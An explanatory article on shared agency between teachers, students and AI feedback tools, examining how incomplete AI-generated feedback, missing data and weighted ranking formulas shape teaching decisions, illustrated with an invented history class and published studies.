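# Human-AI co-agency in education: who decides when AI-generated feedback is incomplete

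## What does it mean for teachers, students and AI tools to share agency?

Human-AI co-agency in education means that teachers, students and AI tools all shape decisions about teaching and learning. An AI tool here is any program that uses machine learning or a language model to comment on student work, grade it, rank students or topics, or recommend what to do next. Schools and universities often use these tools without all the relevant evidence, for instance before grades are in or with no record of a student's circumstances. Someone then has to decide whether to act on the output, and it is not always clear who that is.

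In an invented case, a history teacher has 28 students, who upload essay drafts on Sunday evening. Overnight, an AI tool adds a few comments to each draft and sends the teacher a list of all 28 names in the order she should see them. On Monday she has half an hour, which is only enough time to talk to the first four. The student in nineteenth place writes fluently but has been unable to follow the course for weeks. She rewrites her introduction because a comment recommended it, and nobody talks to her. The students can read their own comments but don't know that the list exists.

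The teacher decided that the nineteenth student would wait, in the sense that she could have called over anyone. But she never compared this student with the four she saw. The tool calculated the order from measurements the vendor chose, and the school had bought the product and left the ranking switched on.

| Decision | What shaped it | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts towards the ranking | The vendor's choice of measurements | The vendor, or the school if the product has settings |
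| The order of the 28 names | The tool's calculation | The teacher, by rearranging or ignoring the list |
| Who gets a conversation on Monday | The list and the half hour available | The teacher |
| What the nineteenth student rewrites | The tool's comment | The student |

### Influence and the final say

In this case, feedback means information about learning. Students receive comments, grades and hints, while teachers receive alerts, summaries and rankings. A student can check a comment against her own draft, but she may never see a ranking that describes her. In *Fostering Human Agency in Age of AI*, Viberg, Poquet and colleagues (2025) therefore make separate recommendations for students and teachers. They argue that students should be able to choose which data they look at and how their feedback appears. They also argue that teachers need displays that show uncertainty and state assumptions,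 because bare metrics and automated recommendations can leave less room for professional judgement.

Agency is the capacity to act intentionally and to influence what happens. In *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) also include informed choice and meaningful control in their definition. A student who accepts every AI comment will look busy in the usage logs, but activity alone is not agency. Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* that learners can click, respond and persist with little control over what they are doing or why.

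Decision authority is a narrower concept, the power to initiate, choose, veto or override a particular decision. A person can have it over one decision but not another. Borchers and colleagues base their Agency Allocation Framework on this idea and reject the assumption that each decision has a single decision-maker. Institutions set policy, platforms turn it into screens and workflows, and algorithms produce rankings and defaults. Educators may approve or override the result, families may have a say in goals or pacing, and students make whatever choices remain.

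Their worked example is a student who gets stuck on a problem in a tutoring program. She can choose to ask for a hint or try again, but the program's settings determine when hints are available, how many attempts she gets and whether unrequested guidance appears. A prominent hint button, or a hint that appears by default after repeated errors, pushes her towards accepting help. The example shows that one party can influence a decision while another has the final say, but it is an illustration rather than an experiment, so it doesn't measure how strong that influence is.

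The history class has the same split between final say and influence. The teacher has the final say over which students she meets, but the software's list has most of the influence on her choice. If the school let the software book appointments without asking her, its output would determine who got a meeting, and she would have influence only through the assignment she had set.

Leading a dialogue with a chatbot is also different from leading the task. A student may type every prompt while the chatbot's replies determine the structure of the essay. In *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026) adopt this distinction from earlier research. They ran a design workshop with 18 students who used ChatGPT with ChatWise, a browser extension that comments on how they use the chatbot, and concluded that a tool meant to protect students' agency can also constrain it, because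 its interventions regulate when and how students reflect.

### From the OECD's co-agency to AI tools

When applied to AI, co-agency means that teachers, students and AI tools all shape a decision, regardless of who has the final say. The term had a different meaning in education before people applied it to AI.

The idea of co-agency comes from the Learning Compass 2030, a framework the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up to describe what students will need in the future. In *EDPC Education and Skills 2030*, a draft for a working meeting in October 2017, Taguma, Barteit and Hannon (2018) wrote that students, peers, parents and teachers "reciprocally co-regulate" their development. The draft includes artificial intelligence among the forces changing the world, along with climate change and growing inequality, but not among the co-agents.

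The OECD's final concept note, *Student Agency for 2030* (2019), defines co-agency as interactive, mutually supportive relationships with parents, teachers, the community and other students that help students progress towards shared goals. The note also includes the "Sun Model", a scale from 0 to 8 that sorts projects by who starts them and who makes the decisions. Students from ten countries created it in 2018 by reworking the sociologist Roger Hart's "ladder of participation". At degree 5, adults consult young people but make the decisions themselves. At degree 7, young people start the project and make every final decision. At degree 8, the highest, young people start the project and share the decisions with adults, so the students ranked shared decision-making above complete control by young people.

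The Sun Model is about young people and adults, but it fits the history class well. Even degree 4 requires that young people know how and why they are involved. The 28 students do not know about the list, so their involvement in the ranking falls below degree 4.

Researchers have extended the term to AI unevenly. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (Hossain, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 publications on AI literacy in education from 2023 to 2025. Forty dealt substantively with agency, but mostly in a limited sense, such as a teacher's intention to adopt AI or skill at writing prompts. The reviewers found that nobody had systematically extended the OECD's concept to relations between people and AI. Some writers use the term anyway. *Reclaiming Epistemic Agency* (Poudyal, 2026) applies it to a redistribution of agency from humans to non-human entities. *From Fear to Framework*, a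 post whose author also wrote a journal article on human-AI co-agency, divides the idea into four questions: who initiates an action, which decisions people delegate and how consequential they are, who can review or intervene, and who is accountable for the result.

The OECD's co-agents support one another and share a goal. A teacher and a student can each change the other, and both can want the student to do well. The essay tool has no stake in whether a student passes, so part of the OECD's idea is lost when it is applied to AI. This is a good reason to define co-agency with AI only by who shapes a decision, and to leave mutual support to the people.

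### Four views of human agency

In June 2025, researchers from several disciplines met at Marbach Castle in Germany to discuss how to preserve human agency as education relies more on AI. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues wrote up the meeting and distinguished four sources of human agency: oversight, complementarity, AI competencies and relational emergence. Their report synthesizes expert discussion and does not test them against each other.

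On the oversight view, people keep their agency by keeping AI under meaningful control. The report adopts four conditions from earlier work by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. People must limit where AI operates in morally sensitive areas, humans and AI must have compatible representations of the task, a person's responsibility must match her actual capacity for control, and there must be a clear link between what the AI does and some human decision. The history teacher nominally oversees the list because she can rearrange it, but with 28 drafts and half an hour she cannot check it, so holding her responsible for the order would violate the third condition. The workshop's participants considered oversight necessary but insufficient, and noted that excessive monitoring can itself reduce agency.

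Complementarity means dividing the work so that each side covers the other's weaknesses. In the history class, the tool might report that eleven drafts confuse the same two treaties, a pattern that would take the teacher an evening to find. She would explain that the confusion arose because she rushed that lesson. The report's own example is PromptHive, which involves educators in co-writing AI-generated feedback. The report contrasts PromptHive with intelligent tutoring systems, which can help students while excluding their teachers. Participants did not agree on whether greater efficiency must reduce human reflection.

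Neither arrangement helps people who cannot judge the output, so some argue that agency depends on AI competencies, such as knowing when to trust, challenge or override a tool. A teacher who uncritically follows an AI-generated lesson plan has given up some agency, whatever rights school policy gives her. With more practice, the nineteenth student might have asked whether her introduction was really the problem. Motivation matters as well as skill. The report cites a study by Demszky and colleagues of professional learning with AI, in which educators who already wanted to improve benefited most from more agency.

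The relational view holds that agency emerges across a network of people, technologies and institutions, and may not belong wholly to the human or the machine. In the report's example, parents may lose part of their role if AI takes over homework help, even though nobody intended this. On this view, the nineteenth student had to wait because of the combination of the list, the short lesson and the school's purchase, not because of any one person.

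The approaches based on oversight, complementarity and competencies all assume that agency belongs to people and focus on how to protect it. The relational view does not make this assumption, which raises the question of whether a tool could have some agency.

### Can a tool be an agent?

Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, observes that people increasingly describe machines as "agents", whether autonomous, conversational or multimodal. The label is weak evidence that machines have agency. If agency is the capacity to act intentionally and to influence what happens, the essay tool clearly meets the second condition, since its list affected who got a conversation, but it is harder to establish that the tool acts intentionally.

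The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe tied intention to practical knowledge, the knowledge a person has of what she is doing and why. Varshney and a co-author use her account to examine how AI tools complicate people's ability to give reasons for their own actions. In the Monday lesson, for example, if someone asks the teacher why she saw one student and not another, she may have to answer that he was higher on the list. That is a reason, but she could not defend it if a parent pressed her. The tool's inputs and weights cause its ranking, and a language model could generate a paragraph that justifies the order, but neither the causes nor the paragraph amounts to an intention to help anybody.

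Several education researchers therefore decline to call tools agents. Viberg, Poquet and colleagues write that generative AI tools do not inherently have agency, though people often treat them as collaborators that do, and that presenting a tool this way affects how people behave towards it. Hossain and colleagues adopt Ben Shneiderman's principles for human-centred AI. They report that he resists the words "teammate" and "partner" because computers should support human activity. Hossain and colleagues themselves accept that a language model takes part in the work of teaching, but not that it has the social position of a partner.

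Defenders of the relational view would say that "who has agency?" is a poorly framed question. For Fan and colleagues, agency depends on how human and AI roles are arranged and on what chances each side has to act, respond and redirect the interaction, and it shifts as the interaction unfolds. *Generativism* (2026), a proposed theory of learning with generative AI, places agency in a cycle in which the learner guides the system, the system produces an output, and the learner interprets and revises it. *Behind the Paper* likewise describes both the view of AI as a mere assistant and the view of it as an autonomous actor as incomplete.

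This describes the history class better than any account with a single decider, but when agency is spread across a network, so is blame, and no one may end up being held responsible. Suppose a student follows a recommended path that later closes off certain courses. Borchers and colleagues ask whether the student, the model, the designer or the institution's policy chose that path, and they find responsibility hard to assign.

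Others argue that only people can be responsible. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues say that AI is not a moral agent, so the duty to build ethical norms into it falls on designers, developers and educators. Poudyal supports this view with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's distinction between intelligence and consciousness. If the distinction holds, no increase in computing power would justify handing moral judgement to a system that has no subjective interest in the outcome. The weakness of this position is that many people could be held responsible, and the easiest one to blame is usually the nearest. Here that is a teacher with half an hour and a list she did not design.

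The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about how an outcome comes about and the other is about who must answer for it. *Generativism* accepts both, since it leaves the learner with ultimate responsibility for work done with AI. The remaining dispute is mainly over the word "agent". The essay tool is not an agent on the definition above, because it lacks intention, but it can still hold decision authority. If the school let it book the appointments, its output would be final, and the school would still be responsible for the result because the software cannot answer for it.

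### Shared action with human accountability

Poudyal tries to build that asymmetry into a model of co-agency. He focuses on epistemic agency, the ability to produce knowledge and judge claims to it. His framework has three dimensions. Relational co-agency requires stating clearly which tasks go to the AI, which go to the students, and who decided this. Regulatory co-agency concerns when AI enters a student's cycle of planning, working and reflecting. Pedagogical co-agency concerns the teacher's changing role and the time, training and support a school provides for it. Human accountability limits all three. People must be able to question what the AI produces, institutions must disclose where its training data came from, and nobody may leave final grades, disciplinary judgements or high-stakes feedback to AI alone.

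He illustrates this with undergraduates who write a literature review with an AI writing assistant. They may have the AI summarise individual sources, but they must construct the argument that links those sources on their own. They write a thesis statement and an outline before they open the assistant. While drafting, they ask it for feedback on the structure of their argument, not on their sentences. They submit the finished review with a short commentary on which suggestions they accepted, changed or rejected, and why. The instructor assesses the commentary along with the review, and she alone is responsible for judging whether the work meets the standard.

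The proposal is conceptual, and Poudyal acknowledges that no empirical evidence yet shows that it improves achievement, equity or teachers' workload. He is also slightly inconsistent about responsibility. At one point he describes human and AI as having "joint responsibility" for an educational outcome, but in the worked example he insists that accountability never falls on the AI, which is the position his framework needs.

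The example is also an easy case, because the students open the assistant themselves and can report what they did with it. The history students have never seen the list, so they cannot write a commentary on it. Their teacher can take responsibility for whom she saw on Monday, but she cannot tell from the 28 names what evidence was missing when the tool ranked them.

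## What does AI-generated feedback leave out?

The history teacher's list is incomplete feedback because it lacks evidence relevant to the decision. Evidence may be missing because it doesn't exist yet, nobody recorded it, the tool overlooked an error in the work, or the tool has no access to it. The cause matters because a school can wait for grades to come in, but waiting won't make a tool find an error it overlooked.

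Grades are the usual example of evidence that doesn't exist yet. The students uploaded drafts on Sunday and the teacher will grade the finished essays weeks later, so the tool ranked all 28 without those grades. The grades will eventually be available, but often too late for a conversation to help.

AI-generated feedback can also miss evidence that was never recorded. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot in which 21 teachers in Washington State used a platform called Colleague AI with more than 600 students. One feature summarises students' conversations with the AI to show the teacher common questions and misconceptions. Teachers rated it among the most helpful parts of the platform. But students could opt out of using AI for any activity, and those who did left no conversation to summarise, so the summary could not show what confused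 them.

A tool can also miss a problem when it has the evidence it needs. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, on handwritten exams from a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. One question asked students to draw the lines that a command produces from five points. The correct drawing joins the first point to the second and the third to the fourth, and leaves the fifth unconnected. One student also joined the fourth to the fifth, and wrote "not stripes" beside the drawing. The AI gave too much weight to the note and awarded full marks.

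Finally, some context never reaches the tool. If the nineteenth student is ill or looks after a parent, her draft doesn't show it. Nor does it show what a teacher has told the class. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a language model penalised students for leaving out steps that the course's conventions let them omit. A school can give the tool its course materials, but it should probably not add personal details such as a student's medical history, which she may have good reasons to keep from a vendor's software.

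### Recall and precision

Two measures separate missed problems from wrong comments. Recall is the share of the problems in a piece of work that the feedback mentions. Precision is the share of the comments that are right. Suppose a draft has ten problems and the tool writes eight comments. Six comments each identify a different problem, and two are wrong. Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 6/8, or 75%.

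Now the teacher reviews the eight comments and deletes the two wrong ones. Precision rises to 100%, but recall stays at 60% because no comment covered the other four problems.

A missed error is harder to notice than a wrong comment. A teacher can check a wrong comment against the passage it refers to, but to find a missed error she has to read the whole draft as if there were no feedback. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that an instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words on each reads and writes 85,000 words in total. The students wrote 75,000 of those, and an instructor who wants to catch omissions in AI feedback still has to read them all. A proper check therefore takes much of the time that the tool was supposed to save.

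Programming courses have a partial safeguard, because automated tests show whether a program works. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026), students could mark AI feedback as poor. In seven of the messages they marked, the model found no issue although the tests were failing. In four more, it proposed a wrong issue and missed the real one. These students could see from the failing tests that something was still wrong. An essay has no such tests, so a short list of comments may mean the essay is good or the tool missed most of its problems.

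Precision is easier to measure than recall. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), a model wrote test cases intended to expose bugs in students' programs. When run, 66% of the tests worked as intended. The correct reference solution failed another 24%, and the remaining 10% exposed no bugs. Measuring recall would have required a list of every bug in every program.

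Early models often did badly on one measure or both. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) reviews several tests of them. On 52 Java programs, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 often had recall close to 100% for three types of error, but precision never rose above 44% because the models kept reporting errors that weren't there. On 30 faulty Python programs, GPT-3.5 identified at least one real error in 28, but it missed at least one other error in ten of those 28 programs, and half of its explanations contained an incorrect statement. GPT-4 did better on a statistics mock exam in January 2024. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) found errors in about 7% of its 2,389 feedback messages, but the study looked for wrong or misleading statements rather than omissions. All these results come from older models,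 so they are weak evidence about the tools that schools can buy now.

### AI and expert feedback on the same work

The exam study by AlGhamdi tested a much stronger model, and the results were mostly good. It covered 400 pieces of feedback, one for each of 20 questions on 20 papers. The feedback was accurate for 92.8% of answers that had lost marks and 97.8% of those with full marks. But only 3 of the 11 drawings that lost marks got accurate feedback. The AI also gave credit to five written answers that used the right vocabulary without explaining the mechanism. Its total scores averaged 0.68 marks above the human ones on a 20-mark exam, which overlooked errors could explain, though there may be other causes. The course instructor alone graded the papers and judged the feedback. Each answer got a single accuracy code, so the study doesn't show what share of individual errors the AI mentioned.

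A marking scheme lists what the model should look for in an exam answer. Students can misunderstand in ways that no marking scheme covers, and the models did worse with these misunderstandings. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared comments from human instructors and three language models on 3,041 answers to open-ended computer science questions at a Spanish university. The models received the question, the student's answer and an ideal answer. The table shows the share of comments that contained each element.

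| Who wrote the comments | Misconception | Missing content | Suggestion | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | 15.0% | 77.7% | 15.8% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.4% | 88.5% | 92.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen-flash | 4.8% | 60.3% | 89.7% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.0% | 63.1% | 74.6% | 78.1% |

The gap was widest on the weakest answers, which instructors graded 0 to 2 out of 10. Instructors flagged a misconception in 31.5% of their comments on these answers, while the models did so in only 5 to 7% of theirs. The models also praised around half of these answers. They would often tell a student who had misunderstood only that her answer left something out.

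These percentages don't measure recall, because nobody had listed the misconceptions that were actually present. Zhao and colleagues also looked for mentions of misconceptions by searching the comments for strings such as "confus" and "incorrect", so a comment that corrected a student tactfully might not count. At least two of the models are small, cheap versions, and a stronger one might well do better.

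*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on school essays and found a different omission. It compared feedback from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 3,021 comments that 61 experienced US teachers had written on 448 essays. After the researchers removed inaccurate and irrelevant comments from both sets, 73% of the models' comments and 48% of the teachers' asked for mechanical fixes such as spelling corrections, so precision doesn't explain the difference. The models less often asked students to connect ideas across the essay, work out what an idea implied or evaluate their own writing. Prompts that asked for more varied feedback mostly changed the wording. The percentages are shares of comments, not essays, so a model that writes many comments could still raise the larger point, but a student would have to find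 it among the spelling corrections.

*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what AI-generated feedback can leave out. A university student had written a paragraph about the shows, books and songs she and her twin were obsessed with. Her teacher liked the details but asked what central idea they were meant to develop and who the audience was. Two models recommended more varied sentences, and a third asked for more details. The advice on sentences was reasonable, but the student could follow all of it and still have a paragraph without a point. The models in this study are older and mostly small, so the example doesn't show how often current models make such omissions. The literature review in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a trial of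 a tool called FeedbackWriter, describes the same focus on grammar over larger problems.

AI-generated feedback may leave out students' errors partly because models tend to describe work as if it were correct. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models released in 2025 with questions on 2,030 images of handwritten school mathematics and compared their answers with teachers'. Every model described work with errors less accurately than work without. In one case a student had drawn twelve squares to represent cups of red paint, and the model answered nine, the number in the correct solutions. For the four models that the researchers examined more closely, between 29% and 35% of the wrong descriptions of faulty work matched what students with correct solutions had done. The gap in accuracy remained after one of the researchers redrew 336 of the responses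 neatly, so messy handwriting doesn't explain it.

When asked directly about errors, some models overlooked them, while others reported errors in correct work. But the general pattern is worrying because, as in Zhao and colleagues' results, the feedback is least reliable for the students who make the most mistakes.

### How much do teachers miss?

Human feedback is also incomplete, and often late or absent. A comparison by Chen and colleagues supports this. They collected 90 student answers from an introductory programming course. The course normally gave students only a right-or-wrong result and sample answers because it lacked the staff to do more. OpenAI's o1 model and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on the answers, and three researchers scored it without knowing who had written it. The model's feedback scored at least 8 out of 10 in 79% of cases, compared with 62% for the assistants,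 who had no time limit. The assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, and two of them were above the model's 8.50. Assistants with more experience in the course did not write better feedback.

This shows how uneven human feedback is, but it is weaker evidence about omissions than it seems. The scoring gave full marks for identifying "one or more critical errors", so a message that identified one error and omitted two others could still get a perfect score.

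There is some more direct evidence of what teachers leave out. Chen and colleagues also describe a study by Dai and colleagues of 103 project proposals, in which instructors often didn't comment on some of the aspects in the marking rubric. GPT-4 did, and a human assessor approved 90.1% of the additional comments. The instructors in the Spanish data, who were much better at flagging misconceptions, suggested an improvement in only 3.3% of their comments on the weakest answers. AlGhamdi compared the two sets of exam grades, re-examined some of them, and found that seven AI grades and six human grades were wrong. The comparison could not reveal errors that both graders had missed.

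In *Partnering with AI* (2025), one teacher conceded that finding a small error in a student's code might take five minutes and that the AI would probably do it far better.

AI feedback shouldn't have to meet a standard of completeness that teachers don't meet either. Herklotz and colleagues point out that in a large course, the realistic alternative may be no individual feedback at all. But none of these studies measured teachers against a full list of the problems in the work, so the share of problems teachers catch is unknown. The studies do suggest that teachers and models tend to miss different things. Models are good at spotting small slips and omitted content, while teachers more often notice that a student has misunderstood something or that an essay has no central idea. A teacher who only checks the AI's comments loses much of the benefit of this difference.

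### Data missing for a reason

Missing evidence would do less harm if it were missing by chance. Statisticians distinguish three cases, which *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) illustrates with surveys. Data are "missing completely at random" when, for example, someone skips a question by accident. They are "missing at random", a confusing name, when the gaps depend only on recorded information, as when members of some demographic groups refuse to answer. They are "missing not at random" when the gaps depend on unrecorded information, as when people with weak opinions skip the question about their opinions.

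In the history class, a failed internet connection might keep a draft out of the system by chance. But when a student uploads nothing because she can't write the essay, the problem the draft would have revealed is also the reason it's missing.

Researchers can sometimes repair gaps in student data. *Missing data and bias in physics education research* (2018) explains that course grades can largely account for which students are missing from test data, so researchers can use them to estimate the missing scores. A tool that ranks drafts during the course can't use this method because the grades don't exist yet.

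Grades can also be missing for a reason. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025), a study of university students' progress, reports that about 42% of the values in its grade-based measures were missing. These values belonged to students who had dropped all their courses without sitting the exams, so a missing value was itself a sign of trouble. A statistical test in the study found no systematic link between missing data and dropping out. This is evidence against assuming the worst about every missing value, but such a test relies on recorded data and can't rule out a link to something nobody recorded.

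Students have different reasons for not using a feedback tool. *Autonomous LLM-generated Feedback for Student Exercises in Introductory Software Engineering Courses* (Metzger, 2026) studied an optional AI feedback tool at a German university. Of 1,140 registered students, 843 took the introductory test and only 314 used the tool. Among the 73 non-users who answered a survey, 17.8% said they had not attempted the exercises, while 12.3% said they had found them easy enough to do without help. Both groups look the same in the usage log. The survey probably understates the size of the first group, because students who skip the exercises are also less likely to answer surveys.

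Students can also have more ordinary reasons for not using AI support. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) reports that 39% of 11,406 students never opened an AI tutor, and that students in science and technology subjects were 20 percentage points less likely to use it than others. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), few students chose the AI material when free to choose, although they had rated it well. Students who leave no record may be the ones who need help most, but the missing record can't establish that. If one of the 28 students uploads no draft next Sunday, her place on the list will depend on how the vendor's software handles missing drafts. If the teacher notices that the draft is missing, she could ask the student why.

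## How does a tool rank priorities from incomplete feedback?

A tool ranks topics or students by turning the evidence it has into numbers, combining them into a score and sorting by that score. Where evidence is missing, the designers must decide what number to use instead. *Surfacing Isolated Learners with Outcome-Independent Mediation of Feedback between Teachers and Students* (Park, Medhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking system with a public formula and gives enough of its numbers for a reader to redo the arithmetic.

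The system was tested in one graduate course on artificial intelligence at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where students could ask an AI teaching assistant called Jill Watson questions. The system ranks the course's 54 topics by how much attention they need, without using grades. For each topic, it stores a decision record of the inputs, score and rank behind the recommendation.

### From three signals to one score

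A signal is a measured quantity that a tool uses as evidence. The system has three, which the formula calls R, D and F.

R is the share of students who seem to have difficulty with a topic. Software matches each question students asked Jill Watson to one or more topics and labels it correct, incorrect or unknown. The system then looks for patterns in these labels that suggest a student is struggling. R is 0.157 for analogical reasoning (25 of the 159 students in the data) and 0.101 for planning (16 students).

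This signal is incomplete in several ways. The software mislabeled 14 of 70 test questions, judged against human labels. A student who never asks Jill Watson anything can't show up as struggling, and at least 120 of the 279 students who answered the course survey were not among the 159. R also counts students without measuring how badly each one is stuck.

D measures disagreement. A survey halfway through the course asked students to rate their own understanding of various topics, and the researchers turned the ratings into a self-reported difficulty, s. D is the distance between the two measures of difficulty:

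D = |R − s|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. If R is 0.30, D is 0.20 whether s is 0.10 or 0.50. A large D might mean that students are confused without knowing it, or that they find a topic hard but don't ask Jill Watson about it.

F stands for teacher friction and comes from five interviews with instructors who had used a dashboard showing students' unresolved questions to Jill Watson. The researchers sorted the instructors' comments into 12 themes and calculated the proportion about trouble using the system or uncertainty about trusting it. The result was 0.220, which is what nine out of 41 coded passages would give. Park and colleagues describe F as a summary of unresolved teacher concerns, but an instructor who finds the dashboard awkward will raise F even without any concern about planning or analogical reasoning.

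The priority score P is a weighted sum of the three signals:

P = 0.70R + 0.20D + 0.10F

The researchers set the weights based on priorities from the project's design sessions rather than fitting them to data. They published the records for two topics, and readers can reproduce both scores.

| Topic | 0.70 × R | 0.20 × D | 0.10 × F | P | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 0.70 × 0.157 = 0.1099 | 0.20 × 0.036 = 0.0072 | 0.10 × 0.220 = 0.0220 | 0.139 | 1 |
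| Planning | 0.70 × 0.101 = 0.0707 | 0.20 × 0.036 = 0.0072 | 0.10 × 0.220 = 0.0220 | 0.100 | 3 |

Frames, a way of representing knowledge, came second. The two topics in the table differ only in R, so nine students account for the whole gap between them.

### How much influence does each party have?

Teachers have no influence on the ranking through this formula, even though their term, F, carries a tenth of the weight. F is 0.220 for every topic, so the teacher term adds the same 0.022 to every score. For planning, that is 22% of the score. The order of the topics would be the same if the researchers doubled the weight of F or removed the term.

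This is an extreme case of a common problem with scores that combine several measures. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, show that a measure's weight is a poor guide to its influence, because influence also depends on how much the measure varies and how it relates to the others. A measure that doesn't vary at all accounts for none of the variation in the total score. In their example, a university dean scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, and weights the three equally. The measures are unrelated, but publications have seven times the variance of the others. Publications then account for about 78% of the variation in the total score, while teaching and administration account for under 2% each.

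The interviews contained information about particular topics, but Park and colleagues used it only to check the ranking afterwards, with a table linking interview themes to topics. If they had calculated a separate F for each topic, teachers could have changed the order, though not easily. At a weight of 0.10, planning would have needed an F 0.392 higher than that of analogical reasoning to tie with it. The interviews could also no longer have served as an independent check.

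Students influence the ranking mostly through the questions they ask. Their survey answers matter too, but in an odd way, because D ignores whether R or s is larger. When students report more difficulty than their questions show, D equals s − R, and the formula becomes:

P = 0.50R + 0.20s + 0.022

Reporting more difficulty then moves the topic up, as one would expect. But when students report less difficulty than their questions show, D equals R − s:

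P = 0.90R − 0.20s + 0.022

Now reporting more difficulty can lower a topic's priority. For an invented topic with an R of 0.30, P is 0.272 when self-reported difficulty is 0.10. P falls to 0.232 when self-reported difficulty rises to 0.30, where the survey and the questions agree, and returns to 0.272 only when it reaches 0.50. A student who reports on the survey that she finds the topic hard may therefore make the instructor less likely to return to it.

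One defence of this is that the designers wanted D to pick out topics where one source of evidence might be misleading, which is less of a concern when the two sources agree. But the two kinds of disagreement call for different teaching. If students underestimate their difficulty, the instructor might set a short exercise that exposes the mistake. If they report difficulty but ask no questions, she might find out why. The published records give D as 0.036 for both topics but leave out s, so they don't show which kind of disagreement occurred.

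The researchers have the most influence over the formula, since they chose the signals, the weights and the rule for missing data. The instructors still decide what to do with the list. Park and colleagues say they don't intend the system to replace instructors' judgement, and it doesn't automatically teach a topic or contact a student.

### What happens when nobody asked?

Only 19 of the 54 topics had survey data. For the other 35, the system sets D to 0, the value it would have if students' self-reports matched their questions exactly. Because D can't be negative, this default can give a topic a lower score than the true value of D would, but never a higher one.

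Suppose the history teacher's school used the same formula to decide which topic she should reteach. Many students have confused two treaties without realising it, so they report little difficulty with them. F is again 0.220 throughout.

| Topic | R | s | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties, with survey data | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.352 |
| Alliances | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.347 |
| Reparations | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.326 |
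| Treaties, without survey data | 0.40 | none | 0 | 0.302 |

The treaties rank first with survey data but fall to third if the survey leaves them out, even though the students are just as confused. D could reveal unrecognised confusion, but only if somebody asks about it.

A different default can change the ranking. If the tool assumed that the treaties have the average D of the two surveyed topics, 0.05, their score would be 0.312 and they would still come third. If it instead dropped the survey term for this topic and scaled up the other two weights to add up to 1, the score would be 0.302 / 0.80, or about 0.378, and the treaties would be first again. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and both use the same evidence.

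Imputation means filling in a missing value. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the OECD warn in their 2008 handbook on composite indicators (scores built from several measures) that every imputation method relies on assumptions. They quote the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who called imputation "both seductive and dangerous" because it can lull people into believing that their data are complete. The handbook recommends a measure of reliability for each imputed value. For the treaties, D could be anything from 0 to 0.60, which puts the score between 0.302 and 0.422. An accurate display would therefore give their rank as a range from first to third.

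The default may have had little effect at Georgia Tech. If an unsurveyed topic had a D of 0.036, like the two published ones, it would lose 0.0072 points, equivalent to about one percentage point of R, or fewer than two of the 159 students. But two published values can't show how large D would have been for the 35 unsurveyed topics. The gaps probably weren't random either. According to its title, the questionnaire covered the first half of the course, so the missing topics may be mostly those taught later.

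### A score for overlooked students

The system also calculates a second score, this time for each student. It is meant to find "isolated learners", students whom no single signal has flagged but who look worrying when several signals are combined. The score averages three risks, each on a scale where higher means more concern:

Student score = 0.35 × understanding risk + 0.35 × help-seeking risk + 0.30 × reflection risk

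Understanding risk is high when a student rates her own understanding of the topics as low. Help-seeking risk is high when she hasn't looked for help on the course's discussion board, or has looked and not found it. Reflection risk is high when she scores low on a questionnaire about how deeply she thinks about what she is learning. A student with a score of at least 0.50 counts as a higher concern.

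Park and colleagues give two examples, which they call Case A and "baseline_flagged".

| Student | Understanding risk | Help-seeking risk | Reflection risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.509 |
| Already flagged by a single signal | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.430 |

The student in Case A rated their understanding at 5.08 out of 6 on average and had one unresolved request for help. No single signal flagged the student, but the combined score narrowly did.

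The other student has an understanding risk of 0.90 but still falls below the threshold, because low risks elsewhere pull the average down. Paruolo and colleagues call this kind of score "compensatory", since strengths on one measure make up for weaknesses on another. No risk can reach the threshold alone. Even a student with the maximum understanding risk of 1.00 would score only 0.35 if the other two risks were zero. A student who asks for help and reflects on their work but still understands almost nothing surely needs attention.

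Park and colleagues' system still flags this student because it uses the combined score in addition to the single signals, one of which had already flagged her. But a school might keep only the combined score, perhaps because one list is easier to use than several, and it would then miss many students. By the published counts, at least one single signal flagged 145 of the 279 students, leaving 134 unflagged. The combined score flagged 25 students, 22 from the first group and three from the second. A school that relied on it alone would therefore add three students but miss 123 whom the single signals had flagged.

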